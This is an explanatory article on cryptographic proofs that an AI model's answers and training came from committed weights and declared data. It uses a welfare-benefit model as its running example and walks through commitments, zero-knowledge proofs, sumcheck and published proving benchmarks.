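# Cryptographic proofs of AI training and inference as assurance the public can check

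## What does checking a claim about an AI system involve?

Cryptographic proofs of AI training and inference are computer files that let outsiders check a statement about a machine-learning model without seeing the model. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in large models) that determine its answers. Inference is running the finished model on an input. These proofs are one kind of technical evidence; others include training records that outsiders can re-run and signed reports from secure chips. Researchers work on such proofs because outsiders usually have to take a developer's or government's word for which model it runs and how that model was made.

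Suppose a government uses a model to decide claims for welfare benefits. It tells the public that the model in use is the version that passed a published audit, and that the developer trained it only on declared data. A woman whose claim the model refused wants to know whether either statement is true.

### Why outsiders cannot tell

The auditors examined a file of model weights some months before she received her decision letter, and nothing in the letter shows that the decision came from those weights. The department may have updated the model since the audit, or its contractor may have substituted a cheaper one, and the letter would look the same.

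*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) gives several reasons why disclosure is an inadequate remedy for automated decisions. Non-experts cannot read source code, and experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. With machine learning, the code shows only the learning method, because the rule that decides cases is learned from data. If the operators keep changing the system, the disclosed version may be out of date before anyone has analysed it. Even if an authority publishes its rule in full, the person affected can still doubt that it used that rule in her case. Testing the system from outside, by submitting made-up cases and comparing the answers, reveals little about inputs that nobody tried, even ones that differ only slightly. The authority's own logs are not sufficient evidence either, because whoever controls a log file can rewrite it.

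*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case in New York City. The city's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to analyse mixtures of DNA from crime scenes. The office won regulatory approval for the program, began using it in criminal cases in 2011, and refused to give defence lawyers the source code or even a working copy to test. Courts admitted the results partly because of the approval. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to hand over the code, and an expert for the defence found a function that discarded data in certain circumstances without notifying the user. The expert argued that someone must have added it after the validation studies and the approval. For Bamberger and colleagues, the central question was whether the result in court was the output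 of the certified program on the relevant data, and the benefit claimant's question has the same form.

The judge saw no legitimate reason for secrecy in that case, and disclosure is the simpler remedy when there is none. But governments and companies often refuse to publish weights, and some of their reasons are good. Kroll and colleagues give several reasons for keeping code and decision rules secret: people who know which signs an authority looks for can avoid them, businesses have trade secrets to protect, and the data may be private, sometimes by law. These reasons also apply to weights. Anyone who had the benefit model could try thousands of versions of a false claim until one passed. The contractor would lose control of its main asset, and the weights can retain traces of past claimants' files used in training.

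The refusal to share the weights prevents the claimant, or someone with a large enough computer, from running her file through the audited model and comparing the answer with her letter. Even with the weights, she would know little about the training data, which nobody can simply read off them. Cryptographic proofs are meant to give her the result of comparing the model's answer with her letter while the weights stay secret.

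### From a claim to a belief

The party that makes the claim and produces the evidence for it is the prover, here the department. The verifier is the person or program that examines the evidence and accepts or rejects the claim. Between the department's announcement and a well-founded belief in the claimant's mind lies a chain of seven links:

1. The claim in words: the model deciding benefit claims is the version that passed the audit.
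2. The formal statement: an exact mathematical claim that stands in for the words.
3. The commitment: a published value that fixes the audited weights, which may stay secret.
4. The evidence: a proof, a record or a signed report that the department supplies.
5. The checking program: software that tests the evidence against the formal statement and the commitment.
6. The verdict: accept or reject.
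7. The person: the claimant, journalist or judge who reads the verdict and decides what to believe about the claim in words.

Any of the seven links can fail even if the other six hold. Each later question about this kind of evidence, such as what resources a proof requires or whether a layperson may rely on one, is about whether one or more of these links hold.

The second link requires substantive decisions about which versions of a program a claim covers. As Bamberger and colleagues point out, the regulator in New York approved the DNA program without defining exactly what it had approved. This left open whether fixing a bug or recompiling the program for another operating system made it a different program. Unidentified employees apparently answered such questions for themselves. A formal statement has to answer them in advance. For the benefit model, somebody must decide whether "the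 version that passed" still covers a copy whose weights the contractor has rounded to fewer digits to make it run faster.

### Fixing the model and the data

Most of the cryptography involved relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any length into a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit of one model weight produces a very different hash. Other files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a feasible way to find one.

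The department can fix the weights without revealing them by hashing them together with a long random number and publishing the result, which is called a commitment. Without the random number, anyone could test a guess at the weights by hashing it and comparing the result with the published hash. Bamberger and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked box that the owner hands over while keeping the key. The recipient cannot see what is inside, and the owner can no longer change it. The commitment is written C = COM(W, r), where W is the weights, r is the random number that serves as the key, and C is the published value. The auditors, who do see the weights, have to confirm that C belongs to the file they tested and print C in their report. Kroll and colleagues ask that an authority fix and record its decision rule before it knows whom it will be deciding about. A department that committed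 afterwards could pick a model to suit refusals it had already made.

Now that C is published, the first half of the government's claim can be stated formally. The claim is that, for a claimant's file x and a decision y, there exist weights W and a number r such that COM(W, r) = C and f(W, x) = y, where f is the published procedure for running the model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates proofs of inference with only the second condition, written as an equation between the model's output and the reported answer, though its general description of the method mentions "the committed model". The second condition alone would hold for any weights that produce the reported answer, including weights the department made up for the purpose. The first condition excludes those by tying W to the published commitment.

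Training data also need a Merkle tree, because people will want to ask about single records in a very large collection. A computer hashes every record, then hashes the resulting fingerprints together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value remains, called the root, which the department publishes. To show that a particular record belongs to the collection, the department supplies the record and one neighbouring fingerprint for each level of the tree, and anyone can use these to recompute the root and compare it with the published one. For a collection of a billion records, that takes 30 fingerprints, less than a kilobyte in total. If the department sorts the records before building the tree, it can also show that a record is absent by producing the two neighbouring records that it would have fallen between. Showing that the developer trained on the collection, or on nothing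 else, requires separate evidence about the training itself.

### Convincing someone without showing the secret

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. They described a prover who exchanges messages with a verifier to convince it that a statement is true. Such a protocol is a zero-knowledge proof if it has three properties. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts. Soundness means that if the statement is false, the verifier accepts only with negligible probability, even if the prover breaks the rules. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true, even if the verifier breaks the rules.

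A proof can be both sound and zero-knowledge, though the two properties seem to conflict. Bamberger and colleagues illustrate this with a story adapted from a book by the mathematician Ron Aharoni. A man claims he can tell at a glance how many needles are on a pine tree. His friend pulls off a handful, keeps it hidden, and asks him how many she is holding. If his claim is true, he can subtract the tree's new count from its old one; otherwise he has to guess. If the handful could be any of a hundred sizes, he has a one in a hundred chance of guessing correctly once, and a one in a million chance of doing so three times in a row. His friend never learns how many needles are on the tree, because he only tells her a number she could have got by counting the needles in her hand.

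That last observation is close to the formal definition. A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier, knowing only that the statement is true, could have produced everything she sees in the exchange by herself (strictly, messages with the same probability distribution). The exchange therefore cannot teach her the secret.

The method in the pine-needle example generalises. By 1986 Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson had found a way to turn any statement that a computer program can verify into a zero-knowledge proof, and Bamberger and colleagues set out the steps. First, the program is translated into a network of dots and lines. The dots can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour if and only if the program would accept the secret data. The prover, who has the secret data, can work out such a colouring. She shuffles the three colours at random,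 commits to each dot's colour by sealing it in its own locked box, and sends the boxes to the verifier. The verifier picks one line at random, the prover opens the boxes for the two dots it joins, and the verifier checks that their colours differ. They then repeat the process with a fresh shuffle.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must join two points of the same colour, so in a network of 1,000 lines each round has at least a one in 1,000 chance of exposing a cheating prover. After 21,000 rounds, the chance that the prover escapes detection is below one in a billion. Because the prover reshuffles the colours each time, the verifier sees only pairs of different colours in random order. This general method is far too slow for proving anything about a large model. Other constructions need less computation, but the amount is still a serious problem.

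### From a private exchange to a public file

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who took part, which makes it awkward for public purposes. A film of the scene under the pine tree would prove nothing, because the two friends could have agreed on the numbers beforehand. Similarly, if the department ran an interactive proof with its auditors, they would have good evidence, but the claimant would have only their word for it.

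Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published the standard solution to this in 1986. It applies to protocols where the verifier only makes random choices in the open, such as choosing a line in the colouring proof. The prover prepares the locked boxes for all the rounds at once. She then hashes the statement together with all the boxes, generating as many digits as she needs, and uses the digits as the verifier's choices. She opens the boxes those choices call for and publishes everything as one file. Anyone can later repeat the hash, derive the same choices and check the opened boxes.

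The method works because the prover cannot learn the choices until she has fixed the boxes, and changing a single box changes all the choices. However, it also lets a cheat retry in private. A one-in-a-billion chance of cheating successfully is low enough when a live verifier is watching, but a cheat with good computers could prepare a billion sets of boxes and publish the one that passed. Designers therefore make the chance of success per attempt far lower, typically about one in 2 to the power of 128, which takes about 89,000 rounds in the 1,000-line example. They also assume that the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers, an assumption that has sometimes failed. Other single-message proofs take their randomness from a string of numbers agreed in advance, so everyone must trust that nobody rigged the string.

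A proof in this form can be publicly checkable, meaning that anyone can check it without the prover's permission, secret data or a large computer. Checkers don't need permission because the proof is a single message. Whether they need secret data or a large computer depends on the proof system. Peng and colleagues note that checking usually takes much less computation than proving and does not require the weights. Proofs that are short and quick to check are called SNARKs. For the benefit model, a newspaper or a claimants' charity could download the department's proofs and check them without asking anyone. The claimants' files would have to stay out of the published statements, so the department would publish a commitment to each file instead and give each claimant the key to her own. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a similar arrangement for government access to encrypted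 data, in which outsiders can audit whether secret records comply with secret rules.

### Four kinds of evidence

A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a committed model gave a particular answer to a particular input. A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that committed weights result from running a stated training procedure on committed data. A record that can be re-run, such as the kind called proof-of-learning, is a log of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) that a verifier tests by repeating some of the steps between them. An attestation is a report of which software a chip loaded, signed by a key inside the chip.

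| Evidence | What the checker has to trust | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference | Cryptographic assumptions and the proof software | Anyone with the proof file, if the proof is a single message |
| Proof of training | Cryptographic assumptions and the proof software | Anyone with the proof file, if the proof is a single message |
| Record that can be re-run | That the repeated steps are a fair sample of the rest | Someone with the checkpoints, the training data and enough computing power |
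| Attestation | The chip's maker and the operator's platform | Anyone with the report, the maker's public keys and the expected software fingerprint |

Attestation and proofs of inference are mainly evidence for the first half of the government's claim, about which model decides. Re-run records and proofs of training are evidence for the second half, about the data. Supporting both halves requires both kinds of evidence, and both must refer to the same commitment. Otherwise the department could prove that it trained one model well and then show good answers from another.

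## How can a proof show which model produced an answer?

For the benefit claim, a proof of inference must show that running the procedure f on the claimant's file x produces the decision y when f uses the secret weights W behind the published commitment C. How a prover can show this depends on the arithmetic in f.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies these lists by large matrices of weights and applies a few non-linear functions, such as exponentials, to the results. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so a proof system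 for language models has to handle matrix products efficiently.

### From decimals to whole numbers

Chips normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation, and the rounding can differ from one chip to another. Proofs need equations that hold exactly, so they use a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and any result that reaches p wraps around. Modulo 101, 60 + 50 is 9, and 98 stands for −3.

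To fit a model into a field, the prover quantises it by multiplying every weight by a fixed scale and rounding to a whole number. With a scale of 256, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 187. Yunxiao Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, converted DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights, into whole numbers to make a provable version called ZK-DeepSeek. The numbers must stay small enough that no sum wraps round. If weights and inputs have 8 bits each, a sum of 4,096 products is at most about 67 million, well below a 31-bit prime. Multiplying two scaled numbers applies the scale twice, so the prover must scale the results back down and round them after each product, and the proof must cover that rounding too.

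The commitment C must then fix the rounded weights, because those are the ones the proof uses. The department runs the rounded network on the claimant's file and records every intermediate value. Cryptographers call this record the witness. The department commits to the parts of the witness that the proof will need. It does this before it learns any of the random choices that will be used to test those parts.

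### Why a random check suffices

Suppose one layer multiplies A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] modulo 101. The correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but a cheating prover reports [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. A checker could find the error by redoing the multiplication. For large matrices, it takes less computation to choose a random vector v and check whether A(Bv) equals the reported product times v. If v = (1, 10), then Bv = (65, 87) and A(Bv) = (37, 38), while the reported product times v is (37, 48). The second entries differ, so the checker rejects the reported product.

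The false product is wrong by 1 in its last position, and the check multiplies that error by the second entry of v. A random v misses the error only if its second entry is 0, which happens with probability 1/101. A cheat cannot improve these odds by adding errors in other positions, because in any row that contains an error, once the other entries of v are fixed, only one value of the entry that multiplies that error makes the row's errors cancel.

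The prover must not know v before reporting the product. A prover who expected (1, 10) could report [[19, 22], [33, 51]], which has two errors but passes the check. In a public proof file, v comes from the Fiat–Shamir hash, so the prover has to fix the product before learning v.

Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. Real systems also use far larger primes than 101. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026), a study of the resources proofs require, reports that field elements are either about 256 bits wide or, in newer systems, 31 to 64 bits. At 256 bits, the chance of missing an error is negligible. With a 31-bit prime, it would be about one in two billion. A cheat could overcome those odds by retrying in private, so designers draw the random values from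 a larger field built on top of the small one.

### The sumcheck protocol

The vector test still requires someone to multiply by the weights, which the claimant's charity does not have. Most provers for large language models avoid this requirement with the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised in 1990. The protocol reduces a claim about a sum of many terms to a claim about one value at a random point.

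Take g(x, y) = 3x + 2xy + y modulo 101. The prover claims that g adds up to 10 over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1. (The four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6.)

1. The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up over the second, and sends g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 8X + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, 5. Since 8 × 5 + 1 = 41, the claim is now that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 41.
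3. The prover sends g(5, X) = 15 + 11X. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 15 and 26, and confirms that they add up to 41.
4. The verifier picks a second challenge, 7, and gets 15 + 11 × 7 = 92. She then works out g(5, 7) = 15 + 70 + 7 = 92 for herself and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 11. Sending the honest message, 8X + 1, would expose him, so he sends, say, 9X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. This agrees with the honest message only at X = 0. At the challenge 5, his message gives 46, but the true sum is 41, so he has to lie again. He sends 15 + 16X, which gives 26 at the challenge 7. The verifier computes 92 instead of 26 and rejects the claim.

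Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a cheating prover has at most a d/p chance of escaping detection in each round. Over n variables, the total chance is at most nd/p, which is 2/101 in the example. The number of variables grows slowly with the number of terms. A sum of 4,096 terms needs 12 variables, because 2 to the power of 12 is 4,096, so the verifier does 12 short rounds of work. The prover still has to go through all the terms, although each round halves the number left.

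Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of this kind. The prover treats a matrix as a function of the binary digits of its row and column numbers and extends the function to the whole field. The verifier picks a random point in the extended product, and sumcheck reduces the claim about that point to one value of the layer's input and one value of its weight matrix. The prover supplies the weight value by opening the commitment. The input value becomes a claim about the previous layer's output, and the same steps repeat back through the network to the claimant's file. The messages leak some information about g, so a zero-knowledge version masks them with random numbers or sends commitments instead.

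In ZK-DeepSeek, Yunxiao Wang builds the test vectors from the powers of one random number, as (1, 10) consists of powers of 10, and writes the test as equations inside a SNARK. For an a-by-n matrix times an n-by-b matrix, this reduces the number of equations from about anb to about an + nb. The prover splits a large product into pieces, proves each piece, and merges the proofs in pairs, each time proving that it has checked both, until one proof remains. The size of that proof does not grow with the model.

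### Looking up what algebra handles badly

Exponentials and similar functions take many additions and multiplications to compute, so provers use tables instead. The prover commits to a table of all valid pairs of inputs and outputs, then proves that every pair it used appears in the table. *NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) uses tables of 65,536 entries. For GELU, a function that many transformers apply inside each layer, the table's average error is 0.026 per cent. Replacing the exact functions with tables changed perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001 in all six combinations of model and text that Wang tested.

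One widely used lookup argument, which Haböck published in 2022, turns membership in the table into a sum. The prover merges each pair into a single number using a random multiplier. Call the merged pairs that the network used q₁, q₂ and so on, call the merged table entries t₁, t₂ and so on, and let mⱼ be the number of times the network used entry tⱼ. The prover commits to these counts, the verifier draws a random α, and the prover shows that

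Σ 1/(α − qᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ).

If every pair comes from the table, the two sides contain the same fractions. If any pair is missing from the table, the left side has a fraction that nothing on the right can cancel, so the two sides agree for only a few possible values of α. Sumcheck can then prove the two sums.

Some operations need no table because the answer is easier to check than to compute. To prove a division, the prover supplies the quotient and confirms it by multiplying back. Normalisation, a step that keeps numbers within a steady range, requires square roots. For these, ZK-DeepSeek takes a whole number s from the prover and checks that the number under the root lies between s² and (s + 1)².

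### Opening the commitments and running the checker

At the end, the proof depends on a few values of the weights at random points. Provers commit to the weights in a way that lets them reveal the value at a single point, with a short proof that it is right. A plain hash of the weights file wouldn't work, because the prover could open it only by revealing the whole file. Some of these commitments use elliptic curves, and others build a Merkle tree over an encoded copy of the data. Xia and colleagues tested both kinds on the same transformer layer. The hash-based proof was about seven times larger, at over 6 megabytes, but took 2.4 seconds to check, compared with about 6 seconds for the elliptic-curve kinds. The two kinds used different fields, so the commitments may not explain the whole difference. Hash-based commitments should also survive quantum computers, which could break the elliptic-curve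 kind. This matters if a court may want to rely on a proof decades later.

The link between the opened values and C is easy to get wrong. Xia and colleagues tested a refactored public release of zkLLM, one of the best-known systems, and found that it rejected truncated inputs and corrupted intermediate values. But it still accepted the proof when they changed the weights, because the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim. They describe this as a limitation of the code. A department that used this release unchanged could prove that it had done the arithmetic correctly with some set of weights, but not which weights, so the proof would not help the claimant.

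*NanoZK* links an answer to a model through a Merkle root of all the model's weights, which the provider publishes. The proof for each layer must show that the layer's weights belong under that root. Each proof also carries commitments to the layer's input and output, and the checker confirms that one layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. For a 32-layer model, Zhaohui Wang puts the chance that a false answer passes at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

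The charity's software then only has to recompute the random challenges by hashing, check the short sums and the openings, and compare C with the auditors' report and y with the decision letter.

### From small networks to whole answers

In January 2023 few people expected such proofs to work for large models. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) compared six proof systems on small networks, including zkCNN, a sumcheck-based system for image-classifying networks. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August 2026 analysis from the IT services firm noze, gives their timings for one small network as 0.008 seconds to run it and 0.6 seconds to prove the run with zkCNN's approach. Cao and colleagues reported an overhead of about 1,000 times, but noze points out that these two timings give a ratio of 75. A later system, ZKML, could prove a pass of GPT-2, a 2019 language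 model whose smallest version has 124 million weights, but needed about an hour on an ordinary processor.

In 2024, zkLLM increased the size of model that could be proved a hundredfold. The paper reports that proving one forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one A100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) and produced a proof under 200 kilobytes. Xia and colleagues ran the public code on a 7-billion-weight model, one layer at a time, and their timings imply about 25 minutes for the whole model. The released version is also interactive, which rules it out for public use.

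Qu, Sun and colleagues designed *zkGPT* in 2025 to produce proofs that anyone can check later. It merges the equations for neighbouring non-linear steps and rearranges the work so that more of it runs in parallel. Proving one pass of GPT-2 took 21.8 seconds on a server without a graphics chip.

A model produces one token per pass, and a decision letter contains hundreds of tokens. Proving each pass separately would mean proving the growing text again and again. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving that the finished text is correct. In a transformer, the scores at each position depend only on earlier tokens, so a single pass over the complete text yields the scores at every position. The proof shows that each token is the one the model would have chosen there. The paper reports proving 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-weight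 version of Google's Gemma 3. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the proving work over several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute.

Xia and colleagues provided some independent confirmation of these rates. On comparable hardware and settings, they measured 57 tokens a minute for Gemma 3, where the developers had reported 64. But that measurement leaves out the time the software first spends running the quantised model and recording the witness. With that stage included, 512 tokens took 1,615 seconds, or about 19 tokens a minute.

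*NanoZK* proves each layer separately, so many machines can work on one answer at once. The widest layer Zhaohui Wang measured was much narrower than GPT-2's and took 94 seconds on one processor. The figure of 68 seconds a layer at GPT-2's width is a projection for graphics chips. *OpenLLM*, a preprint by Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), also divides the work, but by type of operation. It builds a proof for each type and assembles these into proofs for different models, with no exchange of messages between prover and verifier.

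### Why proving is slow

On one layer of a 7-billion-weight model, zkLLM took between 249 and 341 times as long as the plain computation on the same chip. Xia and colleagues give four reasons for slowdowns of this size. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and one multiplication in a 256-bit field takes many of their native operations. The witness includes every intermediate value, so it can be much larger than the model. The prover has to encode and hash all the committed data, or process it with elliptic-curve arithmetic. When the data no longer fits in the chip's memory, the prover must keep moving it in and out.

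Proof systems run out of memory before memory use slows them down. For the 270-million-weight Gemma 3, DeepProve used 60 gigabytes of the host computer's memory with a 64-token prompt and 260 gigabytes with 1,024 tokens. A 7-billion-weight model failed in every configuration Xia and colleagues tried.

The slowest step in producing a proof varies with the prover and the length of the prompt. With a 1,024-token prompt, zkLLM spent the largest share of its time, 36 per cent, on opening commitments. At 2,048 tokens it spent 44 per cent on producing the witness, and openings fell to about a quarter. In another prover, chained sumchecks took over 80 per cent of the time. Special hardware that speeds up only one step therefore helps less than its advertised speed suggests. One design that Xia and colleagues review made the sumcheck part about eight times faster, but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6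 times faster. Of the twenty accelerators they review, only three had been tried on any kind of neural network, and none on a language model.

Some researchers see more promise in changing what the prover has to do. A provider can commit to fixed weights once and reuse the commitment for every answer. If the model runs in small whole numbers that fit the proof system's finite field, the chip's fast matrix units can produce the witness (the intermediate values the proof needs) during the ordinary run, so the provider doesn't have to recompute it slowly afterwards.

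### Two much faster claims

One entry in the November study's table of published proving times is much faster than the rest, at 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, on a single H100 (Nvidia's successor to the A100). Xia and colleagues mark it as a vendor's blog post without peer review. They write that proving takes between about 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token, but the lower figure comes from this entry alone. The next fastest system for proving inference in their table takes about 0.3 seconds per token, for GPT-2.

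The vendor is Attestable, a Tel Aviv company whose founders include former staff of the blockchain firm StarkWare. Globes' *Former SSI engineer founds AI startup in Tel Aviv* (2026) reported that investors had put in nearly $20 million before the company had a product. In August 2026 Attestable announced that it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical, which it said people had considered impossible. In its technical post, as noze describes it, the company is more modest and calls its benchmarks alpha results. The benchmarks cover texts of up to 16,000 tokens, with matrix products rounded to 8-bit whole numbers. The proofs are 4.4 to 7.9 megabytes and take well under a second to check.

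At the claimed 53 tokens a second, a 16,000-token text takes about five minutes to prove. An H100 can run a forward pass over that much text without a proof in a few seconds at most, so the claim implies a slowdown of a hundred times or more, which is in the range that other systems report. The 8-bit matrix products also fit the approach that Xia and colleagues consider promising. But when noze wrote on 12 August, Attestable had not named its proof system or published a soundness analysis, and outsiders had nothing to re-run. A prover can be very fast if its proofs are easy to forge, so the figure is weak evidence of what is possible until outsiders can examine the method.

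A second claim followed in November, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a SNARK system that the company's researchers built with academic cryptographers. Razzaq (2026), in the trade-press report *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives its speed as 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token, so the work per token is much smaller than the model's size suggests. Each claim is somewhat more believable because two groups report similar speeds, but both figures come from the systems' own developers.

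| System | Model | Hardware | Proving | Proof size | Checking | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One A100 | 803 s for one pass over 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | – | Peer-reviewed |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU server | 21.8 s for one pass | – | – | Peer-reviewed |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | CPU server | 174 tokens a minute | – | 1–3.7 s | Peer-reviewed |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | CPU server | 86 tokens a minute | 13–18 MB (measured by Xia and colleagues) | 1–3.7 s | Peer-reviewed |
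| NanoZK | One narrow layer | One CPU | 94 s | 5.7 kB | 1.7 s (attention part) | Peer-reviewed |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | One H100 | 53 tokens a second | 4.4–7.9 MB | 0.16–0.65 s | Vendor's claim |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 | 110 tokens a second | – | – | Press report of the developer's claim |

The rows differ in hardware, text length and level of security, so the table cannot rank the systems.

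### What the proof covers

All these proofs concern f, the exact procedure in the formal statement, which may differ from what the department runs when it decides claims. Most provers work on a quantised copy of the model, in which the numbers are rounded. Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy from this, but even with a small average loss, the two versions may disagree about a borderline claimant. The proof could then show a different answer from the one the department gave, if it decided the claim with the floating-point model and proved a run of the quantised one. The safest course is to decide claims with the quantised model, which the auditors would then have to test.

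Another gap concerns random word selection. The documentation for *DeepProve* describes a proof that runs from the input to the highest-scoring next token, but chat services usually pick at random among the likely tokens. A proof could cover this random choice only if the formal statement also fixed where the random numbers come from. Otherwise, the department could run the model on a claim repeatedly until the model happened to refuse the claim, and then truthfully prove that the committed model had produced the refusal.

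Operators also tend to put hidden instructions in front of the user's text, and these become part of the model's input x. *NanoZK* allows the input to stay secret behind a commitment. If the department used that option for its instructions, it could add a line telling the model to refuse anyone with a foreign bank account, and the proof would still be valid. To rule this out, the department would have to commit to its instructions before it received the claims, and the auditors would have to read them.

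A valid proof also doesn't show that the model is good. Xia and colleagues cite an attack by Gong, Liu and Li in which the provider keeps the advertised design and number of weights but chooses weights that make the network behave like a much smaller one. The proof still verifies because the committed weights did produce the answer. The benefit claimant has some protection because the auditors tested the weights behind C. A customer who knows only that a provider has committed to a 400-billion-weight model has no such protection. Each proof also covers only one answer, so it doesn't show that every claimant gets the committed model.

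### How far this is from commercial use

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways of governing AI systems in use against the documentation of four large providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock. None offered proofs of inference. Ansari classed the technique as "requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years away, because proofs for the largest models cost orders of magnitude more than a commercial service could bear. The study appeared in September 2026, but the documentation it used dates from 22 May, before Attestable's launch and Anthropic's announcement. If either company's figures are correct, the estimate of five to ten years is too pessimistic.

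Anthropic presents FlashProve as research progress and describes products that such proofs could make possible. Today, business customers can get mostly logs. Amazon Bedrock, for example, can record each request and its answer, though this feature is off by default. noze notes that such a log does not show which weights produced the answer.

At the independently measured speeds, proving answers is far too slow for a chat service. Xia and colleagues needed 22 minutes on an A100 to prove a 512-token answer from the 270-million-weight Gemma 3. The benefit department can wait longer. Suppose it decides 1,000 claims a day with a 13-billion-weight model, each file fits into 2,048 tokens, and the decision is a single token, grant or refuse. At zkLLM's reported speed, ten A100s could prove all 1,000 decisions within a day. The department would still need a version of zkLLM that produces proofs the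 public can check and ties them to the committed weights.

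## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

The second half of the government's claim is that the developer trained the benefit model only on declared data. A proof of inference is no help here, because the same weights give the same answers whatever history produced them. A proof of training has to cover that history. Let D be the training data behind a published Merkle root, and let s be a seed, a number from which the software generates all the random choices in the run. The developer must show that it knows D, s and a sequence of weights W₀, W₁, …, W_T such that

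W₀ = init(s), Wₜ₊₁ = step(Wₜ, Bₜ) for every t, and COM(W_T, r) = C,

where Bₜ is the batch of data that D and s assign to step t, and C is the commitment printed in the auditors' report. A large run can have 100,000 steps.

### What a training step adds

In each training step, the software runs the model on a batch and measures how wrong the outputs are, a number called the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change are called gradients. The software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

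A model with a single weight w = 2, which multiplies its input, can illustrate one training step. For the input 3, it predicts 6. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (6 − 5) × 3 = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. A proof of inference would cover only the prediction of 6, while a proof of training must also cover the gradient, the weight update, and the fact that the pair (3, 5) came next in the declared data.

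In a transformer, each matrix product in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the layer's input and one for the gradient of its weights. Developers also train most large models with an update rule such as Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight and applies them using a square root and a division. The proof has to carry these averages from step to step along with the weights.

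The order of the data matters too, because the same records in a different order produce different weights. If the formal statement left the order open, the developer could repeat favoured records or save them for the end. Similarly, a developer that had not committed to its random seed in advance could search afterwards for random choices that suited it.

Finally, the proof for each step ends with a commitment to the new weights, and the next proof must start from that same commitment. Otherwise, the developer could swap the weights between steps. To avoid the need to check 100,000 separate proofs, some designs combine them into one, as ZK-DeepSeek does with the proofs for the pieces of a large matrix product.

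### From a thousand weights to thirteen billion

In 2023, Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first practical protocols in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, but only for logistic regression, a simple statistical method for sorting cases into two categories. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, re-ran the public code on a model with about 1,000 weights. The commitment step took just over an hour, and generating the proof took ten minutes. The proof was 350 megabytes.

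A year later Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, which proves complete training steps for deep networks, including the backward pass. They tested it on a version of VGG-11, an image classifier, with 10.1 million weights. Liang and colleagues quote a proving time of 882 seconds per step. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take about ten days.

Proving how a language model was trained became feasible when researchers chose low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added beside it. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter for the same matrix has 65,536. The prover can commit to the frozen weights once and reuse the commitment at every training step.

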